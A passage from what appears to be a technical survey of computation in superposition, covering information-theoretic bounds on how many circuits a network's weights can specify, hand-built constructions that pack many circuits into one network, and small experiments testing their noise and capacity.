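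The network is 12 neurons wide and about √Q layers deep. It first maps each of the Q inputs to a point on a line, with all the points at least 2 apart, and divides the line into about √Q intervals of about √Q points each. For each interval it stores two very long whole numbers, one encoding the positions of the points and the other their labels. Given an input, the network finds the right interval, goes through the positions in the first number until one matches, and outputs the label at the same place in the second.

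With a million yes/no labels, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this makes 1,000 intervals with 1,000 labels each. A thousand weights can store the labels, but each weight needs a thousand bits. Vardi and colleagues prove that this precision is necessary. With b bits per weight, the VC dimension of a network with N weights is at most of order Nb + N log N. The second term appears because they also let the wiring vary. They also show that a network can use fewer bits per weight if it has more weights. For Q labels and any b up to √Q, about Q/b weights are enough, so the total stays at about Q bits. Using more than √Q bits per weight doesn't reduce the number of weights any further.

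These results concern what weights could do, and Vardi and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training can find such a solution. The figure of 3.6 bits per weight is also far below a thousand. It is doubtful, too, that a million memorised labels count as a million mechanisms. The network runs the same search for every input and only the digits it finds differ, so by the standard of separate use it has one mechanism and a large lookup table.

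### Information outside the weights

Allowing free readouts can make the count absurdly high. For example, a layer with 1,000 neurons could just copy 1,000 inputs, exactly one of which is on at a time. Every yes/no function of the input is then a weighted sum of the activations, with a weight of 1 for each input where the answer is "yes" and 0 for each "no". There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such functions, but the layer computes none of them in any interesting sense, because the readout contains all the answers.

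The same can happen at the input. *Ping pong computation in superposition*, a post by Gibson, describes how to pack many small circuits into one network when only one circuit runs at a time. A commenter objected that the problem allows too much freedom in how each circuit's input enters the network. Each circuit has its own embedding, a linear map that writes its input into the first layer. If this map can be chosen freely, it can send a binary code for the circuit's weights. The rest of the network then only has to be a general emulator that runs whatever circuit it receives, and the same emulator works for any number of circuits.

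The commenter called this trick "pretty silly" because a real network would have to store those bits somewhere. The proposed fix is to require a fixed format, in which the input is followed by a short code that identifies the circuit. For 10,000 circuits, this code needs only 14 bits. A circuit with three layers of 8 × 8 weights has 192 weights, or about 690 bits at 3.6 bits each, so the code is too short to contain them. The person who replied accepted the objection and suggested another safeguard, which they called "hacky". They would consider only circuits that are very deep compared with the network's width. This would help because a single layer of inputs has no room for all the weights of a very deep circuit.

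In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) trained a single network on 50 tasks in sequence. Each task was to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels had been scrambled in a new way. Each task also had a key, a random string of +1s and −1s that contained no information about the task. The network multiplied the inputs to each layer by the current task's key. This recovers the weights learned for that task and gives the weights learned for other tasks random signs, so their contributions mostly cancel.

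After all 50 tasks, accuracy on the last ten averaged 97.6%, compared with 61.8% for an ordinary network trained in the same way. The keys are random, so they hold no information about the tasks. One version generates all its keys as powers of a single key, which adds only one number per task, and it still reached 97.2%. The shared weights therefore do contain all 50 models, but this is not a counterexample because even the smallest network had over 100,000 weights, more than 2,000 for each task.

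Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Supermasks in Superposition*, used a network with fixed random weights to handle 2,500 tasks of the same kind. For each task, they trained a mask that keeps some connections and removes the rest, leaving a subnetwork that does the task. The system can also identify which mask to use from a single image.

Almost all the information here is in the masks. A random number generator can recreate the fixed weights from a single seed, so they take practically no storage. The network has about 315,000 connections and each mask has one bit per connection, so 2,500 masks come to nearly 800 million bits, or about 100 megabytes. This is far more than the tasks should need. The tasks differ only in how they scramble the 784 pixels, and specifying a scrambling takes at most about 6,400 bits.

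Masks still take up much less storage than separate networks. Wortsman and colleagues also divided ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into 100 tasks with ten categories each. Storing a separate network for each task took 10,223 megabytes, and these networks reached 92.6% accuracy. The masks took between 65.5 and 195 megabytes, depending on how many connections they kept, and reached between 86.4% and 89.6%. A single ordinary network takes 102 megabytes, so 100 masks need about as much storage as one or two networks.

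Another version stores the masks in a second network of fixed size, a Hopfield network, which holds patterns in its weights and can recover them later. The information bound applies to these weights as well, so the second network can't store an unlimited number of masks. Wortsman and colleagues show that the Hopfield network can recover the masks for a set of five tasks.

### Shared parts and programs in the input

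If a mask can switch each of a network's K parts on or off, there are 2^K possible combinations. With 20 parts, the network could have over a million behaviours. Like the adder's million sums, these behaviours are not independent, and specifying them all takes no more bits than specifying the parts and their connections. The 20 additional bits that choose a combination for each input come from that input.

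Reuse still lets a network perform far more tasks than it could if each had its own weights, because it only has to store a step once, even if a hundred tasks use it. The information bound allows this because related tasks take fewer bits to specify together than separately.

A network can compute far more functions than it has weights when its input contains the program to run. For example, a text could list all 1,024 combinations of ten yes/no inputs, each with an answer, and then repeat one combination without its answer. A single attention head has to find the matching entry in the list and copy its answer.

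If yes is encoded as +1 and no as −1, the head can score each listed entry by its dot product with the question, multiplied by 5. The matching entry scores 50 and every other entry scores at most 40. An attention head turns scores into shares by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so an entry that scores 10 less than the match gets a share e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times smaller. All the wrong entries together get less than 0.05% of the total share. The head outputs the average of the listed answers, weighted by these shares, which is almost exactly the right answer.

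This head needs 231 weights: 110 to form the question's vector, 110 for the entries' vectors and 11 to copy the answer. It can compute any of the 2¹⁰²⁴ yes/no functions of ten inputs. The weights only contain a lookup procedure, so the function it computes depends entirely on the 1,024 answers in the text.

A language model that follows instructions can do the same with written procedures. A prompt of 1,000 word pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000 can hold up to about 15,600 bits, enough to describe a small program. If a user invents the rules of a game and the model plays by them, most of the bits for those rules are in the prompt. But if the user asks for a translation into French, the prompt only selects a skill that the model's weights have to specify, because the prompt is far too short to contain a French dictionary or grammar.

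### How to count fairly

In Adler and Shavit's parameter-driven algorithms, whatever has to vary from function to function belongs to the parameter string. This suggests that, to count mechanisms fairly, one should fix the architecture, the input format and the readout before choosing the mechanisms, then choose different mechanisms and see which numbers have to change. Every digit of those numbers counts as storage, even if they are in a mask, an embedding or a readout.

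The masked network needs new masks for new tasks, so the masks must be counted too. New answers in Bartlett and colleagues' table require new row weights, each of which counts as 30 bits. The universal AND involves no choice, so its 500 billion ANDs count as one mechanism until another part of the network uses some of them separately. A program in the prompt counts as part of the input, so the network's own mechanism is the interpreter.

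## Constructions that pack many circuits into one network

The counting bound limits how many circuits a network's weights can specify, but the network must also run those circuits on the same weights. Explicit designs show how close a network can get to this limit. The designs below let the designer choose the circuits freely. Capacity here means the number of circuits that fit into a given number of weights, up to constants and logarithms. The designs allow different amounts of error, which greatly affects their capacity.

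### Correcting errors between layers

A layer that computes many ANDs in superposition computes each with a small error, typically about 1/√D. These errors are harmless at the end of a network, but in the middle, the next layer uses the inaccurate values and adds its own errors, so the total error can grow exponentially with depth.

Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute ANDs with layers that remove the errors. A network with D neurons per layer can then emulate a logic circuit with about D^1.5 gates per layer. The network needs twice as many layers as the circuit, which can be very deep. The emulation works on all but a negligible fraction of inputs, as long as only a few gates in each layer output 1.

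In the AND layer, each chosen pair of features has its own random group of neurons. Each neuron in the group has a bias of −1 and a random weight of +1 or −1 on each feature, so it outputs 1 only if both weights are +1 and both features are on. About a quarter of the group has both weights equal to +1, and averaging the outputs of those neurons gives the AND. Other gates can be computed from the AND. For example, OR is the sum of the two features minus their AND.

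The correction layer gives each feature a new random set of about √D neurons, each with a sign of +1 or −1. When a feature is on, it adds the corresponding sign to each neuron in its set, so without errors every neuron's total would be a whole number. Errors shift the totals, and a staircase function rounds them back. The step from 0 to 1 is 3 × (ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)), which is 0 up to x = 1/3 and 1 from x = 2/3 onwards. Eight ReLUs make a staircase from −2 to 2, which turns both 0.9 and 1.2 into exactly 1.

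Rounding fails when a total is off by more than 1/3. With m features on √D neurons each, a neuron receives input from about m/√D features. If each of these is off by about 1/√D in a random direction, the total is off by about

√(m/√D) × 1/√D = √m / D^(3/4)

This stays small as long as m grows no faster than D^1.5, which is where the exponent comes from.

The exponent describes very wide networks, and a rough calculation suggests that a layer of D = 10,000 neurons is still too narrow for it to apply. With 100,000 features, each neuron receives input from 1,000 of them and its total is typically off by 0.32, so many totals would round to the wrong number. To keep nearly all 10,000 totals within 1/3 of the correct value, the typical error has to be about 0.08. That allows only about 6,400 features, fewer than the number of neurons in the layer.

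The design leaves most of the weights' capacity unused, even at widths where it works well. It fits D^1.5 gates into two matrices of D² weights each, or one gate for every 2√D weights, so the number of gates per weight falls as the network grows. Hänni and colleagues thought this could be improved, and suggest that a layer can probably store and compute with about D² features.

They also mention weak evidence that real networks correct errors. Small changes to the activations of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, often leave its output almost unchanged, as one would expect if later layers removed small disturbances.

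### A channel for every output

Adler and Shavit get close to D² by storing features differently. Each active feature adds 1 to a few randomly chosen neurons, on the order of log m of them. The feature is read back by averaging those neurons. The average is about 1 if the feature is on and low if it is off, because its neurons rarely overlap with those of an active feature. A threshold at 1/2 separates the two cases.

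To compute an AND, the network first moves both inputs onto the same set of neurons, called the output's channel. Suppose the channel for "A and B" is neurons 3, 8 and 14, and the channel for "E and F" is neurons 5, 8 and 20. Each active input adds 1 to every neuron in its output's channel, and every neuron has a bias of −1.

- If A and B are on, neurons 3, 8 and 14 output 1. The average is 1 for "A and B" and 1/3 for "E and F".
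- If A and E are on, only neuron 8 outputs 1, so both averages are 1/3.
- If only A is on, every neuron outputs 0.

A threshold at 1/2 gives the right answer each time, but the network cannot apply it to the averages directly because there are far more averages than neurons. Instead, a single D × D matrix averages each channel and writes the result to a new random set of neurons, so the averages never appear as activations. The false averages spread thinly over the new neurons, and the network then applies the threshold to those neurons.

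How many features fit depends on how thinly the false values spread. Take the simplest case, in which the network only moves features to new neurons. An active feature uses about log m neurons, and each of them also belongs to about m log m/D other features. About m log² m/D features therefore read a false value of roughly 1/log m. Each writes this value to about log m of the D new neurons, so the noise on a new neuron is about

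m log² m / D²

Adler and Shavit keep the noise below 1/4, so that a few ReLU steps can round low values to exactly 0 and high values to exactly 1. This requires D to grow like √m log m. With a million features and the unknown constants set to one, D is about 27,600, which gives 36 features per neuron but about 760 weights per feature in each matrix.

These channels work badly for an input that occurs in many ANDs, because it adds 1 to all of their channels and the channels overlap. Adler and Shavit call an input heavy if it occurs in more than the fourth root of the number of ANDs. For pairs of heavy inputs, they assign each input a set of neurons and use the neurons that two sets share, as in the universal AND. Pairs with one heavy and one light input need a third method, which includes a gate that detects when two heavy inputs are on.

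The complete network has a fixed number of layers and makes no mistakes on inputs with at most two active features. Because its outputs have the same format as its inputs, copies of the network can be stacked to any depth. With v active features, the required width grows by a factor of about v × 2^v × log m.

### Why thresholds allow more features

The two designs have very different capacities, D^1.5 and nearly D². Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trace the difference to a limit on linear readouts. Suppose a layer of D neurons stores F features, and each readout gives 1 for its own feature. However one arranges the directions and chooses the readouts, the mean squared response to the other features is at least

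(F − D) / (D(F − 1))

The three-colour network meets this limit exactly. With F = 3 and D = 2, the formula gives 1/4, and pure red produces false readings of −1/2 for green and blue, which square to 1/4. When there are far more features than neurons, the limit is close to 1/D, so a typical false reading is at least about 1/√D.

The design of Hänni and colleagues requires every readout to be accurate to within a small error. Errors of at least 1/√D therefore pass from each AND layer to the correction layer, which tolerates errors of up to about D^(1/4)/√m. The errors can stay within this tolerance only if m is at most about D^1.5. In Adler and Shavit's design, a false reading only has to stay below the threshold. Thresholding then makes the values exactly 0 or 1, so no error reaches the next stage.

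Both designs round, so rounding alone does not explain the difference. The required accuracy also affects how many neurons each feature should use. If every readout must be accurate to within about 1/√D, a single shared neuron must not shift an average by more than that, so each feature needs about √D neurons. With a threshold at 1/2, a shift of 1/log m is harmless, so log m neurons are enough. For 100,000 features in 10,000 neurons, the first design uses 100 neurons per feature and the second about 12, so each neuron serves 1,000 features in the first and about 115 in the second.

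Borobia and colleagues also measured the gap between the two standards. They stored 65,536 features as random directions in 256 dimensions and switched on two at a time. Thresholding identified exactly the right two in at least 95% of trials, although the linear readouts were off by about 0.09 on average. This experiment tests only reading features back, which is easier than computing new ones. Borobia and colleagues call the D^1.5 figure "a template-specific certificate, not an impossibility result".

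### Packing whole networks

The claim that a network can implement at most one operation per weight rests on a more general construction that packs whole networks instead of single gates. The construction combines T small networks, which do unrelated tasks and have n weights each, into one large network that can run any z of them at once. The large network uses about z × T × n weights, up to a logarithmic factor.

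The layers of the large network read from a shared vector and add their results to it, as the layers of a language model do. Each small network stores its values in a random subspace of this vector. The subspaces overlap a little, so each small network also reads some of what the other active ones have written. Each neuron of a small network also has several copies at random places in the large one. Two active networks sometimes use the same neuron, which then gives a wrong value, but the average over all the copies stays nearly right. In a very wide network, errors from shared neurons become negligible, and the overlap between subspaces limits the construction.

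The small networks have T × n weights in total. According to the formula, the large network needs z times as many, ignoring the logarithm. Suppose there are 1,000 small networks, each with ten matrices of 10 × 10 weights, and five run at once. The small networks then have a million weights in total, and the large network needs five million.

Packing saves neurons. Placed side by side, the 1,000 networks would need 10,000 neurons per layer, and the ten large matrices would have a billion entries, all but a million of them zero. The packed network has about 700 neurons per layer and uses its matrix entries much more efficiently, but it still has more weights than the 1,000 networks combined.

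The error calculation for this construction was correct only for one layer. Noise also reaches the inactive networks, and their weights carry it into the next layer. Unless something suppresses the noise, it grows by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer, where d is the number of neurons in a layer of a small network and Td is the number that all the small networks would need per layer if they shared none. Td exceeds D whenever there is any superposition, so the factor is greater than one.

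### The repaired construction

A revised version from 2025 keeps the noise under control. It leaves out the shared vector and uses plain layers, with D neurons in the large network and d neurons in each small one, now called a circuit. It makes three main assumptions:

- The number of active circuits, z, is far below D/d.
- The neurons of an inactive circuit are all at zero, and a little noise does not switch them on.
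- The weights of different circuits are uncorrelated.

The second assumption is crucial. A negative bias can provide the robustness it requires. For example, a neuron with a bias of −0.2 outputs zero unless its weighted inputs add up to more than 0.2. Small modifications can give this robustness to circuits that lack it, without changing what they compute.

The construction divides the D neurons of a layer into d groups. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first group, the second into the second group, and so on, so two neurons of the same circuit never use the same neuron in the layer. Each circuit neuron has S copies within its group, and any two circuits have at most one neuron in common. The next layer reads a circuit neuron by averaging its S copies, so a signal that disturbs one copy shifts the average by only 1/S of the signal's size.

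The number of copies, S, has to be well above z because several active circuits may disturb different copies of the same neuron. But more copies leave room for fewer circuits. With D = 10,000 and d = 10, each group has 1,000 neurons, which form 499,500 pairs. Five copies form ten pairs, and no two circuits may use the same pair, so at most 49,950 circuits fit. With ten copies, the maximum is 11,100. The known method for placing the copies fits fewer circuits than these maximums.

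The large weight matrix is a sum with one term per circuit. Each term averages the copies of that circuit's neurons, multiplies the averages by the circuit's small weight matrix, and writes the results to the circuit's copies in the next layer. The construction reshuffles the copies at every layer so the same circuits do not keep interfering with one another.

This arrangement produces three kinds of error. The first is overlap error, which occurs when an active circuit's signal lands on a neuron that another circuit also uses. In a given group, two circuits have a neuron in common with a probability of about S²d/D. If they do, the other circuit's average shifts by 1/S of the signal. The mean squared error from one active circuit is therefore

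S²d/D × 1/S² = d/D

With z active circuits it is zd/D, so the typical overlap error is √(zd/D), regardless of S.

The second kind, propagation error, appears one layer later and is the largest. By now every inactive circuit has an error of about √(zd/D) in its averages, and its weights pass this error on to its neurons in the next layer. If only inactive circuits use a neuron, its total stays below zero and the ReLU removes the noise. If an active circuit uses the same neuron, the neuron may be on, and the noise gets through. Each of the T circuits contributes its own squared error, zd/D, times the overlap factor, d/D. The typical propagation error is therefore

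√(T × zd/D × d/D) = √(zTd²/D²)

Finally, noise can switch on a neuron that should be off, or switch off one that should be on. This doesn't increase the estimate, because the calculation already assumes that noise passes through every neuron an active circuit uses.

Over later layers, the noise in active circuits adds up like independent random errors, so at layer l it is √(l − 1) times as large as at layer 2. The noise in inactive circuits does not accumulate, because the ReLUs keep removing it.

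Suppose a network with D = 10,000 contains T = 10,000 circuits of width d = 10, of which z = 4 are active. The circuits have 100,000 neurons per layer between them, ten times as many as the network. If a circuit's normal signal has size 1 and the unknown constants are set to one, the formulas give these typical errors in active circuits:

| Layer | With noise suppression | Without noise suppression |
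| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 6.3 |

Without suppression, the noise exceeds the signal by the fourth layer. The first two layers look the same either way, so an experiment with a single computing layer cannot show whether a network has solved this problem.

The first layer is also easier because the designer can choose how each circuit's input enters the network, and uses this choice to apply the circuit's first weight matrix in advance. A fair count of the network's parameters would include those weights.

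### How many circuits fit

For the propagation error to stay below the signal, T can be at most about

D² / (zd²)

If the error may be at most a fraction τ of the signal, the largest possible T is multiplied by τ². The circuits' weights, Td² per layer, then make up at most τ²/z of the network's D². In the example, τ is 0.2 at layer 2 and z is 4, so the share is 1%. The circuits have one million weights per layer and the network has 100 million. The share would reach 100% only with a single active circuit and noise as large as the signal. So this construction never packs in more circuit weights than the network has, and at tolerable noise levels it packs in far fewer.

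This ceiling applies to typical errors. A stricter standard is that every active circuit must work on every allowed input. There are roughly T^z ways to choose the active circuits, and some of them will be unlucky. The largest of many random errors exceeds the typical one by a factor of about √(2 ln(number of draws)), which here is roughly √(2z ln T). Allowing for this lowers the ceiling to about

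D² / (z²d²)

with a further logarithm in the denominator. In the example, the typical error of 0.2 at layer 2 becomes a worst-case error of about 1.7, so some inputs would fail badly. With 1,000 circuits the worst case is about 0.45, which may be tolerable. But 1,000 circuits of width 10 could each have their own neurons in a layer of 10,000, so at this size and standard, superposition gains nothing. As with the D^1.5 design, the advantage appears only in wider networks or with fewer active circuits.

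### Why inactive circuits still cause noise

Storing the circuits' values without computing anything is much cheaper. The number of d-dimensional values that a layer can store is about

(1/d) × e^(D/(8zd))

With D = 10,000, d = 10 and z = 4, the storage figure is about 3.7 trillion, while the ceiling for computation is 250,000 circuits. Doubling the width raises the storage figure to about 10²⁶ but the ceiling for computation to only a million.

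The two kinds of error explain the difference. Only overlap error, √(zd/D), matters for storage, and it depends on the number of active circuits but not on the total. An inactive feature has an activation of zero, so it doesn't interfere with the others. Adding features only makes an unlucky overlap somewhat more likely, so their number can grow exponentially.

Propagation error depends on T because, as with a sum of rank-one pieces, all T terms stay in the weight matrix even when most of their circuits are inactive. Each term multiplies its input, including any noise, and passes the result on.

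A network can only limit where this noise goes. In the repaired construction, noise enters a circuit through the neurons the circuit uses, since a neuron that lets a signal through also lets noise through. A circuit that used most of the network's neurons would pick up noise from nearly every other circuit. This suggests that circuits in superposition should each use only a small fraction of the neurons, unless networks can remove noise some other way, perhaps through operations outside the plain layers, such as the normalisation steps in language models.

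In the construction, very few neurons are on at once, whereas about 20% of the neurons in GPT-2's plain layers are active on a typical input. This higher activity is not evidence against computation in superposition, because a pair of neurons can suppress noise while both are on as well as while both are off. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is flat below 0 and above 1, so small disturbances have no effect in either range.

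### How much room is left

A construction proves that a certain capacity is possible, but not that it is the maximum. The D^1.5 result, for example, is not an upper limit, because a different coding scheme comes close to D². Proving an upper limit requires an argument that covers all designs, such as the counting bound.

For ANDs with ordered outputs, the best design here falls short of the counting bound by only a logarithmic factor, but the gap is larger for whole circuits. If every weight in a circuit matters and needs as many bits as a weight of the large network can hold, the counting bound is about D²/d² circuits. The repaired construction falls short of this by a factor of z, or z² in the worst case, in addition to logarithmic factors and the margin needed to keep noise low. The counting bound does not require the factor of z, because the number of bits needed to specify the circuits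 does not depend on how many run at once. Better noise control might therefore close part of the gap. For instance, Gibson's design removes the interference error when only one circuit runs at a time.

Real circuits may also violate the assumption that their weights are uncorrelated. Circuits that do similar things can share parts, which reduces the number of weights they need. But their errors can then point in the same direction, so in the worst cases the total error can grow in proportion to the number of circuits instead of its square root.

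## Tests on networks with hand-set weights

The formulas for packing circuits describe very wide networks and leave out constant factors, so they do not show how many circuits fit into a network of ordinary size. To find out, researchers have used programs to set every weight according to a design, and have then run the resulting network. They mainly measure capacity as the number of weights in the circuits divided by the number of weights in the network.

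### Rotating 557 vectors

*Circuits in Superposition 2*, by Linda Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq, tests its construction by packing 557 circuits into a network with 1,000 neurons per layer. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional unit vector by a fixed angle in each of five layers. The angle is chosen at random for each circuit.

Plain rotations break one of the construction's assumptions. An inactive circuit has to output zero even when it receives a little noise, but a rotation passes noise on at full strength. Each circuit therefore also has an on-indicator α, which is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if it is not. If r is one coordinate of the rotated vector, the circuit computes

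ReLU(r + 2α − 1) − α

When α is 1, this equals r, because r is never below −1. When α is 0, it equals ReLU(r − 1), which is zero because r never exceeds 1.

The circuits also have to correct noise in the on-indicator α, so they use two neurons to compute a step function, ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5). This is 0 for α up to 0.25 and 1 from 0.75 onwards, so an indicator of 0.95 returns to 1. A single neuron computing ReLU(2α − 1) would also map 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, but it would double any error near 1. An indicator of 0.95 would then fall to 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 over four layers. With two neurons for the indicator and two for the vector, each circuit has width 4.

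The construction also requires the weights of different circuits to be uncorrelated, but they were correlated because all 557 circuits compute their on-indicators in the same way. Linsefors and Bushnaq split each circuit's weights into the mean over all circuits and the circuit's deviation from it. They embedded the deviations as planned and gave the mean a separate matrix, with small negative weights that cancel the interference on average.

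The network holds 557 circuits, the most the placement method allows at this width. Together they have 2,228 neurons per layer, which share the network's 1,000. Each circuit neuron has six copies, so each network neuron serves about 13 circuits.

Always guessing the average vector, which is zero, gives an error of 1, so a circuit is useful only if its error is below 1.

| Active circuits | Rotations before the average error reached the baseline | Rotations that every circuit passed in every test |
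| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 3 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The tests covered all 557 possibilities for one active circuit, and 55,700 random combinations each for two and three. There are about 28.6 million possible triples, so the true worst case could be worse than the measured one.

The errors grew much faster than the theory predicted. With one active circuit, the formula gives a typical error of just under 0.2 after the fifth rotation, but the measured error was already at least 1. The formula assumes that noise never switches on neurons that only inactive circuits use, but in the test it did. Once the error in an inactive circuit's on-indicator exceeds 0.25, the step function lets some of it through. Neurons that should be off then switch on and pass on more noise, which switches on still more neurons. Linsefors and Bushnaq call this a "seizure".

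A rough calculation suggests why a second active circuit does so much harm. If an active circuit shares a neuron with an inactive one, the inactive circuit's on-indicator shifts by 1/6, or about 0.17, which the step function removes. If two active circuits each share a different neuron with it, the shift is 0.33, which is above the threshold. Any two circuits share a neuron with probability about 0.13, so about ten of the 555 inactive circuits overlap with both active circuits already in the first layer.

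A network could avoid seizures by storing the original on-indicators separately and copying them from layer to layer. This works only if the set of active circuits is known from the start. Linsefors and Bushnaq wanted a more general method because they expect the results of early layers in real networks to determine which circuits later layers use. Extra layers could correct errors in the on-indicators, but not in the vectors, which can point in any direction.

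Each of the 557 circuits has 16 weights per layer, for a total of 8,912, or 0.9% of the 1,000,000 weights in a layer's matrix. The asymptotic ceiling of D²/d² would be 62,500 circuits, 112 times as many. Even 0.9% overstates how much the network implements, because the circuits differ only in their angles, so the network uses about four million weights to implement only 557 independently chosen numbers.

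In tests, the construction worked as calculated when Td²/D² was below 0.004. At this width, that allows 250 circuits, exactly as many as would fit without sharing neurons. The network can hold more only if the circuits can tolerate more noise than the theory allows for. Wider networks should do better, because the limit grows with the square of the width. If the same threshold holds for a layer of 10,000 neurons, it allows 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as would fit without sharing.

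### One circuit at a time

The design in *Ping pong computation in superposition* has no noise but can run only one circuit at a time. Gibson divides a layer's D neurons into D/d blocks of d neurons, the width of one circuit. An ordered pair of block numbers identifies each circuit, so there are D²/d² circuits. The running circuit's data moves from the first block in its pair to the second, then back, and so on.

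In circuit (3, 7), for example, the input is in block 3 and all other blocks are at zero. The weights from block 3 to block 7 belong to this circuit, so block 7 receives the correct weighted sums. Block 3 also connects to every other block through weights that belong to other circuits, such as (3, 8). The neurons that hold the address "7" cancel the effect of those connections by sending a large negative input to every block except block 7, so the ReLUs set those blocks to exactly zero. The neurons that hold the address "3" supply the circuit's biases. In the next layer, the two addresses swap roles and the result goes back to block 3.

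An address can be a one-hot code, with one neuron per block and only one of them on, or a shorter binary code. A binary code is enough to suppress the unselected blocks, because each block can receive a large negative input for every digit of the address that differs from its own number. Supplying the biases requires a one-hot code, because with 128 blocks, weighted sums of seven binary digits cannot produce all 128 freely chosen sets of biases.

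Gibson tested an earlier version in which both addresses were one-hot. The network had 1,024 neurons for data and 256 for addresses, and contained 16,384 circuits of width 8 with random weights. The test used only one layer, but such layers can be stacked because the output has the same format as the input.

These circuits have 1,048,576 weights and 131,072 biases. The network's layer has 1,638,400 weights and 1,280 biases, so the circuits' parameter count is 72% of the layer's, compared with under 1% in the rotation network. The binary code would reduce the width to 1,159 and raise the share to 88%. The share is somewhat lower for deeper circuits, because the design needs two additional layers to load the input into the right block and unload the output. It would be about two thirds for circuits with six layers.

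This is possible because only one circuit is active at a time. Each data neuron serves 128 circuits, but each connection between data blocks belongs to only one circuit in any layer. The inactive circuits' weights either receive zeros or feed into suppressed blocks. Because the circuits share neurons but not weights, the design can approach one circuit weight per network weight but cannot exceed it.

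The design fails when two circuits are active at once, say (3, 7) and (5, 9). Blocks 7 and 9 both have to be open, so block 7 also receives the data from block 5, multiplied by the weights of an unrelated circuit, (5, 7). This error is as large as the signal. The network also has to be given the right address, which a real network would have to compute in an earlier step.

Gibson distrusts designs with any noise in the middle layers, because later layers can greatly amplify small errors. An alternative is a design that is exactly right on most inputs and badly wrong on a few. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, another of Gibson's posts, uses this approach to identify the few active items in a long list. Each item has its own random set of neurons, and an active item switches on its whole set. The layer clips the activations so that they do not add up when active items share a neuron,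 and an item counts as active only if every neuron in its set is on.

In one example, there are 50,000 items and 200 neurons, with ten neurons assigned to each item. When five items are active, the network never misses any of them, but on just under 1% of inputs it wrongly reports an inactive one as active. Increasing the width makes these errors exponentially rarer. The scheme identifies the active items but does not run any circuits, so at most it could help with the on-indicators.

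### Two neurons for any number of names

The networks in another handcrafted pair must each determine whether a first name and a last name belong to the same person. There are eight people, and no two share a first or last name. The input has one position for each first name and one for each last name.

The first design gives each person a three-digit binary number and uses two neurons for each digit. One neuron takes input from every name with a 0 in that position, and the other from every name with a 1. All weights are 1 and all biases are −1, so a neuron outputs 1 only if both names have its digit. Two names that belong to the same person activate three neurons, one for each digit. Names of different people differ in at least one digit, so they activate at most two. The output layer sums the activations and applies a threshold of 2.5. Sixty-four people would need six digits and therefore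 twelve neurons.

The second design needs only two neurons for any number of people. Each first name has its own score, such as 5, and the matching last name has the opposite score, −5. One neuron computes ReLU of the sum of the two scores, and the other computes ReLU of minus the sum. If the names match, the scores cancel and both neurons output zero. Otherwise one neuron outputs a positive number, and the network rejects the pair.

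For 64 people, a network with one neuron per person makes a useful comparison:

| Design | Neurons | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One neuron per person | 64 | 8,321 |
| Binary numbers | 12 | 1,561 |
| Cancelling scores | 2 | 261 |

The last design always has two neurons, but each additional person adds four weights because both names connect to both neurons. A million people would need four million weights, so the network never stores more pairs than it has weights.

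This network also needs precise weights, because all the scores must be different. Telling 64 scores apart takes six bits per score, and telling a million apart takes twenty. At 3.6 bits per weight, a neuron could distinguish only about twelve scores, so a longer list would need more neurons. The network still satisfies the information bound, since specifying which of 64 last names goes with each first name takes 296 bits and 64 six-bit scores hold 384. In trained two-neuron versions of this network, random changes of about 10% to each parameter caused mistakes.

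The two designs also leave different information for later layers. In the binary design, the active neurons identify the person, so a later layer could look up their profession. In the two-neuron design, every correct pair produces the same two zeros, so a later layer can't tell which person was named. By the standard of separate use, this design has a single mechanism, which compares two scores, and the names are entries in a table.

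The idea for the second design came from a trained network with six neurons. Some of its neurons worked roughly as in the binary design, while others formed pairs with cancelling scores. A small number of neurons is therefore poor evidence of computation in superposition. *The Ball and the Box* concludes more generally that a width far below the number of features is consistent with several different mechanisms.

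### How far formulas can mislead at real sizes

The rotation network and the ping-pong network have the same leading formula for the number of circuits, D²/d². The ping-pong network reached exactly that number in a test with 1,024 data neurons, while the rotation network was unreliable at less than a hundredth of it. The difference comes from noise and the number of circuits active at once, both of which the formula leaves out.

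Logarithmic factors can mislead in the other direction. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for setting the weights of a plain two-layer block so that it stores facts, such as which capital belongs to which country. The first layer has random weights and turns each country's vector into a longer vector of features. The second layer's weights are a sum with one term per fact. Each term adds a capital's vector to the output, scaled by how well the input's features match those of its country. The other facts add noise, which stays small as long as the number of weights is well above F log F for F facts. Up to a constant factor, F log F is also the minimum set by the information bound, since choosing one of F answers for each fact takes log₂ F bits.

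In theory, the new construction needs fewer parameters than an earlier one by a factor of log¹¹ F, which is about 40 billion for 10,000 facts. In experiments, the earlier construction needed only 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the best version of the new one. The bound proved for the earlier construction is evidently far higher than the number of parameters it needs in practice.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* that even the new construction needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained block that stores the same facts. The rotation network's 0.9% may likewise reflect a wasteful design, so it is weak evidence about how many circuits training could fit into the same weights.

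## Small networks trained to compute more functions than they have neurons

Networks with hand-set weights do not show whether training would find similar solutions. To test this, researchers have trained small networks on tasks with more functions than neurons and then examined the weights. Most of these experiments measure capacity in functions per neuron, but functions per weight can also be calculated from the published network sizes.

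### A toy model with a misleading score

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced a task called compressed computation as a test case for methods that split a network's weights into mechanisms. The network has 100 inputs and must output x + ReLU(x) for each input x. In each example, most inputs are zero and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. Fixed random weights write the inputs into 1,000 dimensions, and the same weights read the outputs back. The network has only 50 ReLU neurons between these two steps. A residual connection carries the input past the neurons and adds it to their output, which supplies the x, so the neurons only have to supply the 100 ReLU functions.

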